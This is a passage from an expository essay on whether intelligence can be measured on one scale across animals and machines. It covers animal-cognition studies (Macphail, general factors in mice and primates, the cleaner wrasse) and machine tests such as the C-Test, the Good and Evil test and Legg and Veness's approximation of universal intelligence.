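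Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to infinitely many voters. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is a list of the groups of voters that are large enough to win. If a group is on the list, so is every group that contains it. If two groups are on the list, so is the group of voters they have in common. For any group, either it or the group of everyone outside it is on the list, but not both. Some ultrafilters have no dictator. With one of these, any two agents of the kind Alexander considers are either ranked or tied, and if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z.

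Nobody can use this method, because mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist but that no specific one can be constructed. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently. The even-numbered environments may be a winning group in one ultrafilter and a losing group in another, so an agent that does better in exactly those environments will win one election and lose the other. Alexander accepts this and thinks that different electorates may measure different types of intelligence. He also thinks that choosing an ultrafilter can cover many decisions that someone writing a formula would have to make separately.

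One of those decisions is how much risk an agent should take. Alexander compares an agent that stops playing once it has earned a total reward of 1 with an otherwise identical agent that keeps playing. If environments never give negative rewards, the second agent can't do worse. If they sometimes do, it may earn much more or lose everything it had, and which agent is more intelligent depends on how we feel about risk. Legg and Hutter's formula averages rewards, so it treats a guaranteed reward of 0.5 as equal to an even chance of 1 or nothing.

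### What a fixed weighting provides

Once researchers have chosen a reference machine, every agent has a definite universal intelligence score, even if nobody can calculate it, so there is a fact about which of two agents scores higher. A consumer price index is similar. Statisticians have to decide which goods to include and how much each counts, but after that the inflation rate isn't a matter of opinion. When people disagree about whether a crow or a chess program is more intelligent, using a formula at least requires them to specify which environments they have in mind.

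Some comparisons will also survive a change of weights. Suppose that switching machines can change any complexity by at most *c* bits in either direction. The environments in which X does better might then lose weight by a factor of up to 2^*c*, and those in which Y does better might gain weight by the same factor. X is certain to stay ahead only if its total weighted advantage is more than 4^*c* times Y's. In the toy example, X's advantage in environment A is 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.0625, and Y's advantage in environment B is 0.8 × 1/32 = 0.025. The ratio is 2.5, which is less than 4, so changing each complexity by one bit can reverse the ranking. For a change of ten bits, the ratio would have to be over a million. Even very compact translation programs between real computer languages take hundreds of bits, so the guarantee covers hardly any comparisons. Real changes of machine may well alter the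 weights less than the worst case, but this has to be checked for each pair of agents and machines.

Fixing the weights doesn't establish that they are the right ones, or that different weights would give the same ranking. When every price has gone up, a price index rises whatever basket it uses. But no ranking of two agents over all computable environments holds under every weighting, because each agent has buddy environments in which it beats the other.

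If we restrict the range of environments, some rankings no longer depend much on the weights. Suppose we include only environments that a child might meet in a house, and leave out those that somebody designed to reward picking up a spoon. An adult may then do at least as well as a toddler in nearly all of them, so almost any sensible weights will put the adult first. The claim that the adult is more intelligent is then about as secure as the claim that prices have risen when nearly every price has gone up. For a crow and a chess program, even a sensible range will contain many environments where the crow does better and many where the program does. Two researchers who weight these environments differently can rank the pair in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

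## Do animal species differ on a common scale of intelligence?

Psychologists can't test a crow in every computable environment, so they compare species on a few tasks that several can attempt, such as finding the cup that hides a peanut. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed the experiments and concluded that they gave no good reason to believe in the differences most people would expect, such as monkeys doing better than pigeons and pigeons doing better than goldfish. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) quotes his verdict that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates".

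Macphail made an exception for humans, who he thought had a unique capacity for language. He called a difference between species qualitative if one has a mental mechanism that the other lacks, and quantitative if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently, for instance by learning faster. He believed that all non-human vertebrates learn mainly by forming associations, and that nobody had shown any of them to be better at it than the rest.

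### Contextual variables

Macphail knew that species often get different scores. He attributed this to contextual variables, which are differences in senses, body, motivation or training that affect scores but are not differences in intelligence. The term comes from the psychologist M. E. Bitterman. In 1965, he wrote about tasks in which the experimenter keeps switching which of two choices earns food. Rats get quicker at adjusting to each switch, but the fish in his experiments did not. Fish may be unable to learn this, or the fish he tested may have had trouble seeing the stimuli or making the response, or may not have been hungry enough to try.

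An experimenter can check any one of these explanations. If fish do no better at any of several levels of hunger, hunger is probably not the reason. But the reason could still be the water temperature, the time between trials or the taste of the food. Macphail wrote, "There is no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables." This makes his claim hard to refute, because a pigeon's success at a task supports it, but a failure may only show that nobody has found the right conditions yet.

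When Macphail defended the claim in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1987, most of the commentaries printed with his article were hostile. Patricia Goldman-Rakic and Todd Preuss called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". Another commentator objected that nobody can say whether quantitative differences in intelligence exist without an agreed definition that provides a scale. This is a good objection, but it applies equally to people who rank monkeys above pigeons.

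Researchers have since found the right conditions surprisingly often. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes a task in which an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and must choose it over a vertical line. The experimenter then switches to new stimuli, such as red and green. An animal that has learned only what to do with circles and lines must start again, but one that has learned to choose whatever matches should succeed at once. Infant chimpanzees needed 816 trials to reach about 85% correct with the original stimuli, and stayed at that level in their first 24 trials with new ones. In early studies, pigeons mostly failed when the stimuli changed.

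Pigeons that pecked the sample once or not at all before choosing failed to match new stimuli, while those that had to peck it 10 or 20 times succeeded. In a later experiment, pigeons failed even after 20 pecks, because they had trained with only two stimuli. Two stimuli allow four arrangements of sample and choices, which a pigeon can memorise. Three stimuli allow twelve, and pigeons that trained with three matched new stimuli about as well as monkeys.

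Pigeons also seemed unable to remember the middle of a list. Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to peck or touch five items in the order A, B, C, D, E. When an experimenter then shows only two of the items, monkeys respond in the right order for every pair, but pigeons do no better than chance on pairs from the middle, such as B and C. Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden switch from lists to pairs confused the pigeons. They taught four pigeons a list of four items and mixed a few trials with just B and C into the ordinary ones. All four birds did very well over the 16 test trials.

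Similar scores don't prove that two species solve a problem in the same way. Suppose an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then has to choose between B and D for the first time. It might choose B because it has worked out the whole order, but it could also do so without working out any order. In one model, the animal treats the new pair as B and C a third of the time and chooses B, treats it as C and D another third of the time and avoids D, and treats it as unfamiliar the rest of the time and guesses. It therefore chooses B in five-sixths of trials, or 83%. Many species score close to this. Colombo and Scarf think such simple processes may explain the success of monkeys as well as pigeons.

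Colombo and Scarf conclude that Macphail was right that nonhuman species don't differ qualitatively in intelligence, but wrong that they don't differ quantitatively. For example, monkeys can match new stimuli after training with two stimuli and touching the sample once, while pigeons need more help. Colombo and Scarf suggest that the main difference in intelligence between species is how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions before an animal succeeds. Most of the papers that Colombo and colleagues collected in 2021, on animals from eels to parrots, reached the same conclusion. Some contributors also pointed out that failing to find a difference between a few pigeons and a few monkeys is weak evidence that there is none, and recommended statistics that can distinguish evidence of equality from a lack of data.

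Counting the special arrangements that a species needs turns contextual variables into a measure, but the measure may favour primates. Experimenters are primates, and they design tasks that seem natural to an animal with hands and good colour vision. Monkeys might need more special arrangements than pigeons on tasks designed to suit pigeons.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the idea that researchers can isolate an animal's intelligence by subtracting the effects of its body and senses. In one experiment they cite, three species of primate watched sleight-of-hand tricks, and how well they predicted the outcome depended on how far their species can move its thumbs against its fingers. In another, human babies watched somebody move a hidden toy but still looked for it in its old hiding place. When researchers attached weights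 to their arms, the babies looked in the right place. If changing a baby's arms changes what it seems to know about a hidden toy, the arms are not just a source of measurement error.

These examples show that bodies can affect thinking, but they don't show that researchers should stop correcting for bodily differences. If a pigeon fails because it can't see the screen, we learn nothing about its memory, however closely its eyes and brain have evolved together. Barton and Barrett's argument is stronger against the assumption that whatever remains after these corrections will be the same kind of thing in every species.

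### Individuals and species

The claim that animals have general intelligence can mean two things. It can mean that individuals of the same species who do well on one test tend to do well on others, as humans do, or that some species do better than others across many tests. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) uses *g* for the general factor among individuals and *G* for the one among species.

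Neither implies the other. Suppose that three crows, three rats and three dogs each take a test that depends on sight and another that depends on smell, with these invented scores:

| Species | Sight and smell scores of the three animals | Average sight score | Average smell score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 7 and 1, 8 and 2, 9 and 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Rat | 4 and 4, 5 and 5, 6 and 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Dog | 1 and 7, 2 and 8, 3 and 9 | 2 | 8 |

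Within each species, the animal that does best on one test also does best on the other, and the correlation is perfect. But the species with the best average on the sight test has the worst on the smell test, so the correlation between species averages is perfectly negative. A researcher who studied only dogs would find a strong general factor, but it would not help decide whether dogs are more intelligent than crows, because the answer depends entirely on the test.

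Conversely, there can be a clear *G* across two species but no *g* within either. This could happen if every chimpanzee did about equally well on all tests, every lemur did about equally badly, and the small differences between individuals within each species were due to chance. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that standard statistical methods estimate an individual's ability relative to a population, so estimates from two populations are not properly comparable even if both took the same tests.

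### General factors within species

The best evidence for *g* in other animals comes from mice. A typical set of tests includes finding the way through a maze, telling smells apart, learning where a platform lies under water, and learning which signals come before a shock. Burkart and colleagues review about fifteen such studies and report that a general factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variation in scores. One exception is a study of 60 mice in which the main factor accounted for only 19%, and the researchers concluded that there was no *g*.

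Mouse researchers have also tested whether contextual variables, such as calmness, fitness or activity, explain why some mice do better at everything. Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 43 mice six learning tasks and took 21 other measurements, including running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Speed, strength and fear did not explain the general factor, although mice that explored more tended to score higher. In a later experiment, drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more but did not improve their learning.

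Studies of other animals are smaller and less consistent. Among 30 rhesus macaques that took six tests, a general factor accounted for 48% of the variation. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, found a general factor in a group of 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In a study of 68 border collies, a general factor accounted for 17% of the variation. In three studies of wild or wild-caught birds, with between 11 and 21 individuals each, it accounted for 27.5%, 34% and 44%. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, also report a general factor in pigeons.

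Whether researchers find *g* in chimpanzees can depend on their statistical method. Esther Herrmann and colleagues analysed 106 chimpanzees' results on 15 tasks and found two factors, one for spatial tasks and one for a mixture of others, but no *g*. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 similar tasks and did find *g*. Scores were fairly stable when 86 of the animals repeated the tests two years later. Herrmann's team assigned the tasks to categories in advance, while Hopkins's team derived the categories from the data. Even in Hopkins's study, *g* seemed to disappear when the researchers used a common technique that sorts tests into separate clusters. Herrmann's team also found no *g* in 105 two-year-old children, so their method might have missed it in the chimpanzees.

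The choice of tests can matter just as much. van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, raised pheasants under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. They found no significant general factor across all nine. But when they analyzed every possible set of six tasks, 14 of the 84 sets produced a significant factor, which accounted for 28% to 35% of the variation. A team using only one of those 14 sets could have reported evidence of general intelligence in pheasants.

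Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of tests and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). If scores on both tests follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.185 means that an animal above average on one test has about a 56% chance of being above average on the other, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated. Poirier and colleagues consider their result relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

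It may seem odd that such weak correlations can produce a factor that accounts for a third of the variation. The explanation is partly arithmetic. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the main factor in the most common type of analysis accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

If six tests have an average correlation of 0.185, the first factor accounts for 32% of the variation. Even if the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for 17%, because each test contributes a sixth of the variation. With 13 tests and the same average correlation of 0.185, the first factor accounts for only 25%, and reaching 40% would require an average correlation of 0.35. A factor that accounts for 40% of the variation across many human tests is therefore much better evidence of a general ability than one that accounts for 40% across a few animal tests.

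Poor measurement could also produce low correlations. If a pheasant's score on a colour test depends mostly on whether something startled it that morning, the score won't correlate well with its scores on other tests. Van Horik and colleagues found little consistency even between two versions of the same kind of task. This makes it hard to tell whether pheasants lack a general ability or the tests are too noisy to detect one.

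Another check is whether *g* predicts anything outside the laboratory, as it predicts school results, job performance and health in humans. Legg and Hutter wondered what could count as later success for a rat. Biologists usually use survival and offspring. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert and recorded which ones survived the dry season. Mice that were better at solving problems and at holding back a useless response survived longer, but a combined score for general intelligence did not explain survival. In a wild bird, *General cognitive performance declines with female age* found that females with higher general scores raised fewer young that left the nest. A general factor in these animals may be real, but it hasn't yet been shown to have the practical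 importance it has in humans.

### Ranking the primates

The most ambitious attempt to rank species is a 2006 analysis by Robert Deaner and colleagues, which Burkart and colleagues describe. It combined published experiments that tested 24 groups of primates, mostly genera, on nine kinds of task. Some tasks required the animal to reach around a barrier, use a tool or pull whichever string was attached to food. Others required it to pick the odd one out or adjust when the rewarded choice changed. No experiment included all 24 groups, so the researchers gave each group a single score, chosen so that the scores best predicted which of any two groups would do better.

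One score per genus predicted 85% of the rankings correctly. The great apes (chimpanzees and bonobos, gorillas, and orangutans) scored above all the other genera, and genera with bigger brains tended to score higher. If the tasks had measured unrelated abilities, a single score would have predicted far fewer of the rankings.

In 2011, Simon Reader and colleagues searched the scientific literature on 62 primate species for reports of five kinds of behaviour: inventing something new, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving other animals. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation. Ranking the species by this factor gave an order that agreed fairly well with Deaner's, although his data came from experiments on captive animals. This agreement, the kind Regnault looked for between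 thermometers, is probably the best evidence that a group of species differs along one broad dimension.

But the two rankings are not completely independent, because both include tool use. Most of the tasks also involve handling objects, and primates differ in how well they can do this. Burkart and colleagues point out that a general factor will look stronger in a sample that runs from lemurs to gorillas than in one of twenty similar monkeys. Researchers who reanalysed the scores of 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks found no general factor among individuals or among species. Burkart and colleagues reply that individual scores are very noisy, and that four of the seven species were great apes, which are too similar for small differences to show. *A Modular Mind?* describes another comparison, in which a general factor could not explain the differences between long-tailed macaques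 and olive baboons.

A single ranking could also appear without any general ability. Suppose that lemurs have one specialised skill, monkeys have that skill and a second, and apes have both and a third. Apes would then score higher than monkeys, and monkeys higher than lemurs. Burkart and colleagues doubt this explanation because it doesn't predict that *G* correlates with brain size. But extra skills might well require extra brain tissue, so the correlation doesn't rule out this explanation.

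The critics who replied to their review made a more general objection. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction rather than a trait, and that we can't infer from it how minds work or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make much the same point in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. The objection is fair when it comes to causes, but an abstraction can still be useful for prediction. For example, Deaner's ranking would help someone predict whether a gorilla or a lemur would do better at a new puzzle.

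### Reaching around a transparent cylinder

Deaner's team had to combine experiments with different procedures. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, mostly mammals. According to *The comparative science of “self-control”*, an animal in the first task repeatedly found food in one place, then watched someone move it to another, and failed if it searched the old place. In the second task, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

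Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted success better than any other measure the researchers tried. Species that lived in larger groups did not do notably better, which was evidence against the idea that social life drove the evolution of self-control.

Studies of birds soon complicated this result. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that ravens reached around the cylinder correctly every time, jackdaws 97% of the time and New Caledonian crows 92%. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird with a far smaller brain also did well. Brain volume may predict scores among mammals, but it can't be a common scale for mammals and birds.

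Results from parrots cast doubt on the task. Parrots are as good as great apes and crows at giving up a small piece of food now for a better one later, which seems to take more self-control than reaching around a cylinder. But *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* reports that they did much worse than crows on the cylinder task and improved quickly with practice. A parrot may fail because it acts on impulse or because it has never encountered a transparent wall. An animal that has lived behind glass in a zoo for years has an advantage that has little to do with self-control.

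*Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (2025) reanalysed MacLean's results from the task in which food was moved. Monkeys and apes were the only group that did clearly better than chance, and the only one in which species with bigger brains scored higher. The study concludes that this kind of self-control is unique to monkeys and apes. Its conclusion about birds rests on only three species, which is little evidence for a claim about birds in general.

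The largest recent study of this kind, *Big-team science reveals that patterns of inhibitory control variation in teleost fishes* (Prétôt, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), measured how well 444 fish from 22 species held back a useless response. It was part of *ManyFishes*, one of several projects in which many laboratories use the same procedure so that they can test more animals. Species differed a great deal, but close relatives were only slightly more alike than distant ones, unlike in earlier studies of mammals and birds. Results also varied within species, partly between laboratories. If each laboratory had tested a different species, a ranking of the species would partly have reflected differences between laboratories.

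### Apes, children and ravens

Herrmann and colleagues designed the Primate Cognition Test Battery to find out whether humans are better than other apes at everything or only at some things. Its 16 tasks cover the physical world (space, quantities and causes) and the social world (learning from others, communicating, and understanding what others see or intend). In 2007 they gave it to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half:

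| Group | Correct on physical tasks | Correct on social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 35% |

If the children had been more intelligent overall, they should have led in both columns. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young humans have a special set of social skills, which later lets them learn the rest from other people. On that view, an adult human's lead over a chimpanzee at physical tasks owes a lot to culture.

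Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair. The person who pointed at cups and looked at hidden objects was human, so only the children were reading cues from their own species. The children also sat with a parent, while the apes were often behind a barrier. Children might score below 74% if they had to read the gaze of an unfamiliar chimpanzee through a fence. This objection mainly concerns the social tasks, so it doesn't affect the finding that chimpanzees did about as well as the children on the physical ones.

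In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues adapted the battery for beaks and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens at the ages of four, eight, twelve and sixteen months. By four months the ravens did about as well as the adult apes in the earlier study, except on spatial tasks. This result counts against ranking all apes above all birds. But the sample was very small, and ravens raised and trained by humans may be better than wild ones at reading human gestures. A tube made for a beak may also be easier or harder to use than one made for a hand, so similar scores do not necessarily mean similar ability.

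### The cleaner wrasse

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse is a finger-sized reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Some of these clients live nearby and will wait, while others travel across the reef and will go to another cleaner if they have to wait. A cleaner that serves the travellers first gets to eat from both.

In 2012 Lucie Salwiczek and colleagues turned this situation into a test. An animal sees two plates that look different but hold the same food. If it eats from one particular plate first, the experimenter leaves the other in place, and the animal can eat from both. If it starts with the other plate, the experimenter takes the remaining one away. The first bite is equally good either way, so the animal has to learn from what happens to the plate it didn't choose.

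Adult cleaner wrasse learned quickly which plate to choose first, and learned again when the experimenters reversed the rule. Most of the chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys were still choosing at random after 100 trials. This result conflicts with a strict ranking that puts apes at the top, but is easy to explain if animals are good at the problems they meet every day. Young cleaners also failed, which suggests that the adults had learned from experience with clients, the fish they clean.

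Later results complicate the explanation. Grey parrots learned the task without any experience of cleaning fish. Pigeons failed until experimenters made them wait between choosing a plate and getting the food. Monkeys improved when Laurent Prétôt and colleagues changed the procedure. By Colombo and Scarf's standard, the wrasse would be more intelligent than the monkeys, at least on this task, because the monkeys needed special arrangements and the wrasse did not.

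According to *Cognitive evolution in major vertebrate clades*, by Bonin, Engle and Bshary, the wrasse can recognise itself in a mirror, take account of what another fish can see, and wait for better food about as long as some monkeys. But it shows no sign of a general factor. The correlations between individuals' scores on tests of flexibility, self-control and counting were all close to zero, and some were negative.

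It also seems to lack working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds and update it. In one experiment, a fish ate from one of two plates, waited five to ten seconds, and then had to choose the other plate to get more food, but it chose at random. The same species can remember which plates it has visited when the visits are minutes apart, so the problem isn't memory in general. The fish also failed three other tests of working memory.

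Bonin and colleagues suggest that fish, and perhaps other cold-blooded animals, can't choose what to pay attention to, and that only events around them can shift their attention. They also suggest that an animal can make up for a limited ability with many opportunities to learn, such as those a cleaner wrasse gets from dealing with clients all day. They stress that researchers need to test many more species. If Bonin and colleagues are right, vertebrates differ qualitatively in a way that Macphail denied. A defender of Macphail could reply that pigeons also once seemed unable to match.

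### Separate abilities or one dimension

The wrasse's results are a good argument for measuring abilities separately. Averaging its scores for working memory, learning from delayed rewards and self-control would hide both its success against chimpanzees and its failure with the two plates. Specific abilities are also easier to define, and a researcher who measures only one can look for the contextual variables that affect it. Colombo and Scarf favour this approach, and agree with a commentator on Macphail who considered general intelligence in animals too hard to measure. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, summarise a meeting of neuroscientists who worked on animals from flies to macaques, and ask whether defining intelligence is useful to their field or a distraction.

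A list of abilities requires someone to decide where one ability ends and another begins, and van Horik's pheasants were inconsistent even on two tests of the same supposed ability. A list of separate scores also gives no reason to expect the broad patterns found across species. Among primates, laboratory tasks and field reports produce similar rankings. Among birds, species that often invent new ways of feeding also tend to use tools more, learn faster in experiments and do better at colonising new places.

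Barton and Barrett compare the search for a single dimension of intelligence to judging engines by how fast they accelerate. Acceleration works as a measure for comparing cars, though it leaves out most of what is interesting about an engine, and it becomes less useful as the comparison expands to include aeroplanes. They add that acceleration is at least a real, directly measurable property, while intelligence is an abstraction from human culture.

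Primates have similar eyes, hands and brains, so much the same set of tasks suits them all. A rough ordering of primates with great apes near the top is well supported, though it doesn't separate species that rank close together or show how far apart they are. Researchers can also compare ravens with primates on some tasks if they adapt the equipment. Some tasks favour chimpanzees and others favour cleaner wrasse, and the data so far don't show how to weigh tests of working memory against the two-plate task.

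## Can one test be fair to humans, animals and machines?

The cleaner wrasse can rank among the best laboratory animals on the two-plate task and among the worst on a test of working memory. Such tasks would be easier to compare if their difficulty didn't depend on who was taking them. Psychologists usually call a puzzle hard if few people solve it, but crows and programs may struggle with different puzzles. In 1998 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo began publishing an alternative, the C-Test, in which a computer calculates each puzzle's difficulty from the puzzle alone.

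### Letter series

People who take the C-Test continue a series of letters or fill in a gap, much as in an IQ test. The alphabet runs in a circle, so *a* follows *z*. Legg and Hutter reproduce several items, including these three:

| Series | Answer | Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, d, g, j, … | m | Go forward three letters each time | 9 |
| a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g | Alternate between a series that goes back one letter and a series that goes forward two | 12 |
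| a, y, w, _, w, u, w, u, s | y | Go back two letters at a time in groups of three, and start each group two letters earlier | 13 |

The difficulty of a series is its Levin's Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that takes running time into account. For each program that prints the series, the program's length in bits is added to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and Kt is the smallest of these totals. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 20, and so does a 15-bit program that runs for 32 steps. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. A computer can look for the rule behind a series by trying out programs and giving the short ones more time. Kt is roughly the base-2 logarithm of how long that search takes, so each extra point of difficulty roughly doubles the search time.

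Each item must also have only one reasonable answer. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that the C-Test rejects. If the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, the next letter is *c*. If the rule is to write *a* once and every other letter twice, the next letter is *d*. The two programs are about equally long, so neither answer is clearly better. The series a, b, c, a passes because every short program that produces it continues with *b*. The same requirement rules out the formula that continued 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, because its program is much longer than the one for even numbers.

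*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that in early trials, people did worse on items with a higher Kt, and their scores correlated with their IQs. This is encouraging because the difficulty ratings weren't based on any data about people. But a fairly simple program can also do well on letter series without being able to do much else, and a crow can't take the test at all. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) mentions the further criticism that the test is static. Nothing the test taker does affects what comes next, whereas an animal that chases its prey in the wrong direction soon faces a different problem.

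### Good and Evil

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a test made of small interactive worlds that give rewards. In principle, a tester could reward a child with points, an ape with fruit and a program with numbers. They called it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test starts with simple worlds, makes them more complex after a success and simpler after a failure, and also adjusts its speed, so that it can suit slow and fast agents of any ability.

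The designers allowed only worlds in which an agent that acts at random earns zero on average and no agent can get stuck where its actions no longer affect its rewards. The second condition removes the hells that Leike and Hutter used to make AIXI fail. It also removes anything like a cliff, where one mistake is final, although many animals need to be good at avoiding such mistakes.

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test to Q-learning and to 20 people, who were PhD students, researchers and teachers at a university. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation and adjusts its estimates as rewards come in.

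The player and two characters, called Good and Evil, move around a small network of cells. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits, Evil leaves negative ones, and each repeats a fixed pattern of moves. The player can see both characters but has to find out which is which. The test had seven such exercises, from 20 turns in a network of three cells to 80 turns in a network of nine, and took a person a little over 20 minutes. The researchers drew the cells as coloured squares and the characters as neutral symbols, because a skull for Evil would have given people a hint that the program didn't get.

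Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.51). Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, though the people were less affected.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded from the similar scores of people and Q-learning that something was wrong with the test, because they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. They had given the program some advantages, such as choosing its settings by trying 400 combinations in advance, but they doubted that this fully explained the result. They mainly suspected the test's weighting, which favoured simple worlds with short, fixed patterns. Such worlds leave little room for building on earlier lessons or dealing with other agents, so the researchers proposed giving more weight to worlds that reward these abilities.

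This reasoning is risky, because people happen to be good at both. If a tester keeps changing the weights until people come out ahead, she can't cite the scores as evidence that people are more intelligent. But testers have to rely partly on earlier judgements. The first makers of thermometers would have thrown away an instrument that gave the same reading in snow and in boiling water. Thermometers later proved reliable enough for people to trust them over their own sense of warmth, but no collection of general intelligence tests is yet reliable enough to justify rejecting the judgement that a university lecturer is more intelligent than Q-learning.

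### Ranking programs by random worlds

Shane Legg and Joel Veness tested only programs, for which the expected order was clearer. Their 2011 approximation of universal intelligence avoids calculating the complexity of each environment. They generated environments from random programs in a tiny programming language, which makes simple environments come up more often, as the formula requires. They then ran each agent in a large sample of these environments and averaged its rewards.

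An agent that acted at random scored about zero, and one that chose whichever action had the highest average reward so far did somewhat better. Versions of Q-learning scored higher still. MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that a real computer can run, scored highest. It learns to predict its environment and samples possible futures before it acts. Most AI researchers would have expected this order, and it resembles the one Legg and Hutter had argued for without calculating any scores.

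The result is good evidence that the formula can be made into a working test for simple learning programs, but much weaker evidence about anything else. A program can play 100,000 rounds in each of thousands of meaningless games. A person would give up long before that, and rewarding a crow for that many rounds would take an enormous amount of food.

### How hard and how evenly

Two agents can earn the same total score in very different ways. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* therefore proposes two numbers for each agent. Capability reflects the difficulty of the tasks the agent can solve, and generality reflects how consistently it solves tasks up to that difficulty. Unlike the general factor *g*, neither number depends on how other agents perform.

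Suppose a test has 40 puzzles, with ten in each of four bands of difficulty. Half of the puzzles in each band are about numbers and half are about shapes. Agent A solves every puzzle in the two easier bands and none in the harder ones. Agent B solves every number puzzle, however hard, and no shape puzzles:

| Difficulty | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 to 2 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
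| 2 to 3 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

Capability, Ψ, is the area under a graph of the agent's success rate against difficulty. A succeeds 100% of the time over two units of difficulty and B succeeds 50% of the time over four, so each has a capability of 2. The next step is to find a quantity *M*, which is the same area with each success multiplied by its difficulty. It is 2 for A and 4 for B, because more of B's successes are on hard puzzles. The agent's spread is

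√(2*M* − Ψ²),

which is √(4 − 4) = 0 for A and √(8 − 4) = 2 for B. Generality is 1 divided by the spread, so B's is 1/2 and A's is infinite. A normalised version runs from −1 to 1. On this scale A scores 1, B scores 0, and an agent that solved only the hardest puzzles would score −1.

The calculation doesn't use the distinction between puzzles about numbers and puzzles about shapes. This is an advantage because it is hard to say where one animal ability ends and another begins. A general agent is also predictable. You can tell whether A will solve a puzzle from A's capability and the puzzle's difficulty, but for B you also need to know what the puzzle is about.

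The paper applies the two numbers to several existing sets of results. On C-Test letter series, the 48 people tested were mostly more general than the 12 programs. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps between letters solved some hard series but failed on easy ones that used a different kind of rule, much like agent B. In the Good and Evil experiment, people and Q-learning had similar capability, but Q-learning was more general. When 496 people tried to collect as many dots as possible in a set of mazes, their average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of them did relatively better on harder mazes than on easier ones.

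In an object-recognition experiment, humans, macaques and six artificial neural networks from the 2010s saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and chose which of two clear pictures matched it. Humans had the highest capability and the highest generality. Humans and macaques did consistently well on the easiest pictures, while every network failed on some of them. Ten rats took a different test, in which they had to recognise a new smell among up to 72. Their generality was low, because the number of smells to remember did little to predict whether a rat would succeed. The two tests have separate scales, so the results can't show whether a rat is more general than a person.

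Which test-taker ranks as most capable also depends on how the tester measures difficulty. The paper illustrates this with 419 programs that identify species of iris from the size of their petals and sepals. If a flower counts as hard to identify when the flowers most like it belong to other species, the most capable program is a neural network. If it counts as hard when a decision tree needs many questions to identify it, the most capable is a much simpler statistical method, even though the programs' answers are the same in both cases. Kt is a reasonable measure of difficulty for letter series, but nobody has a comparable measure for relating their difficulty to that of opening a jar as an octopus does.

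### Learning from little

None of these scores accounts for how an agent acquired its abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a game by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knows at the start) and its experience.

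His formula includes, for each task, a fraction of the form

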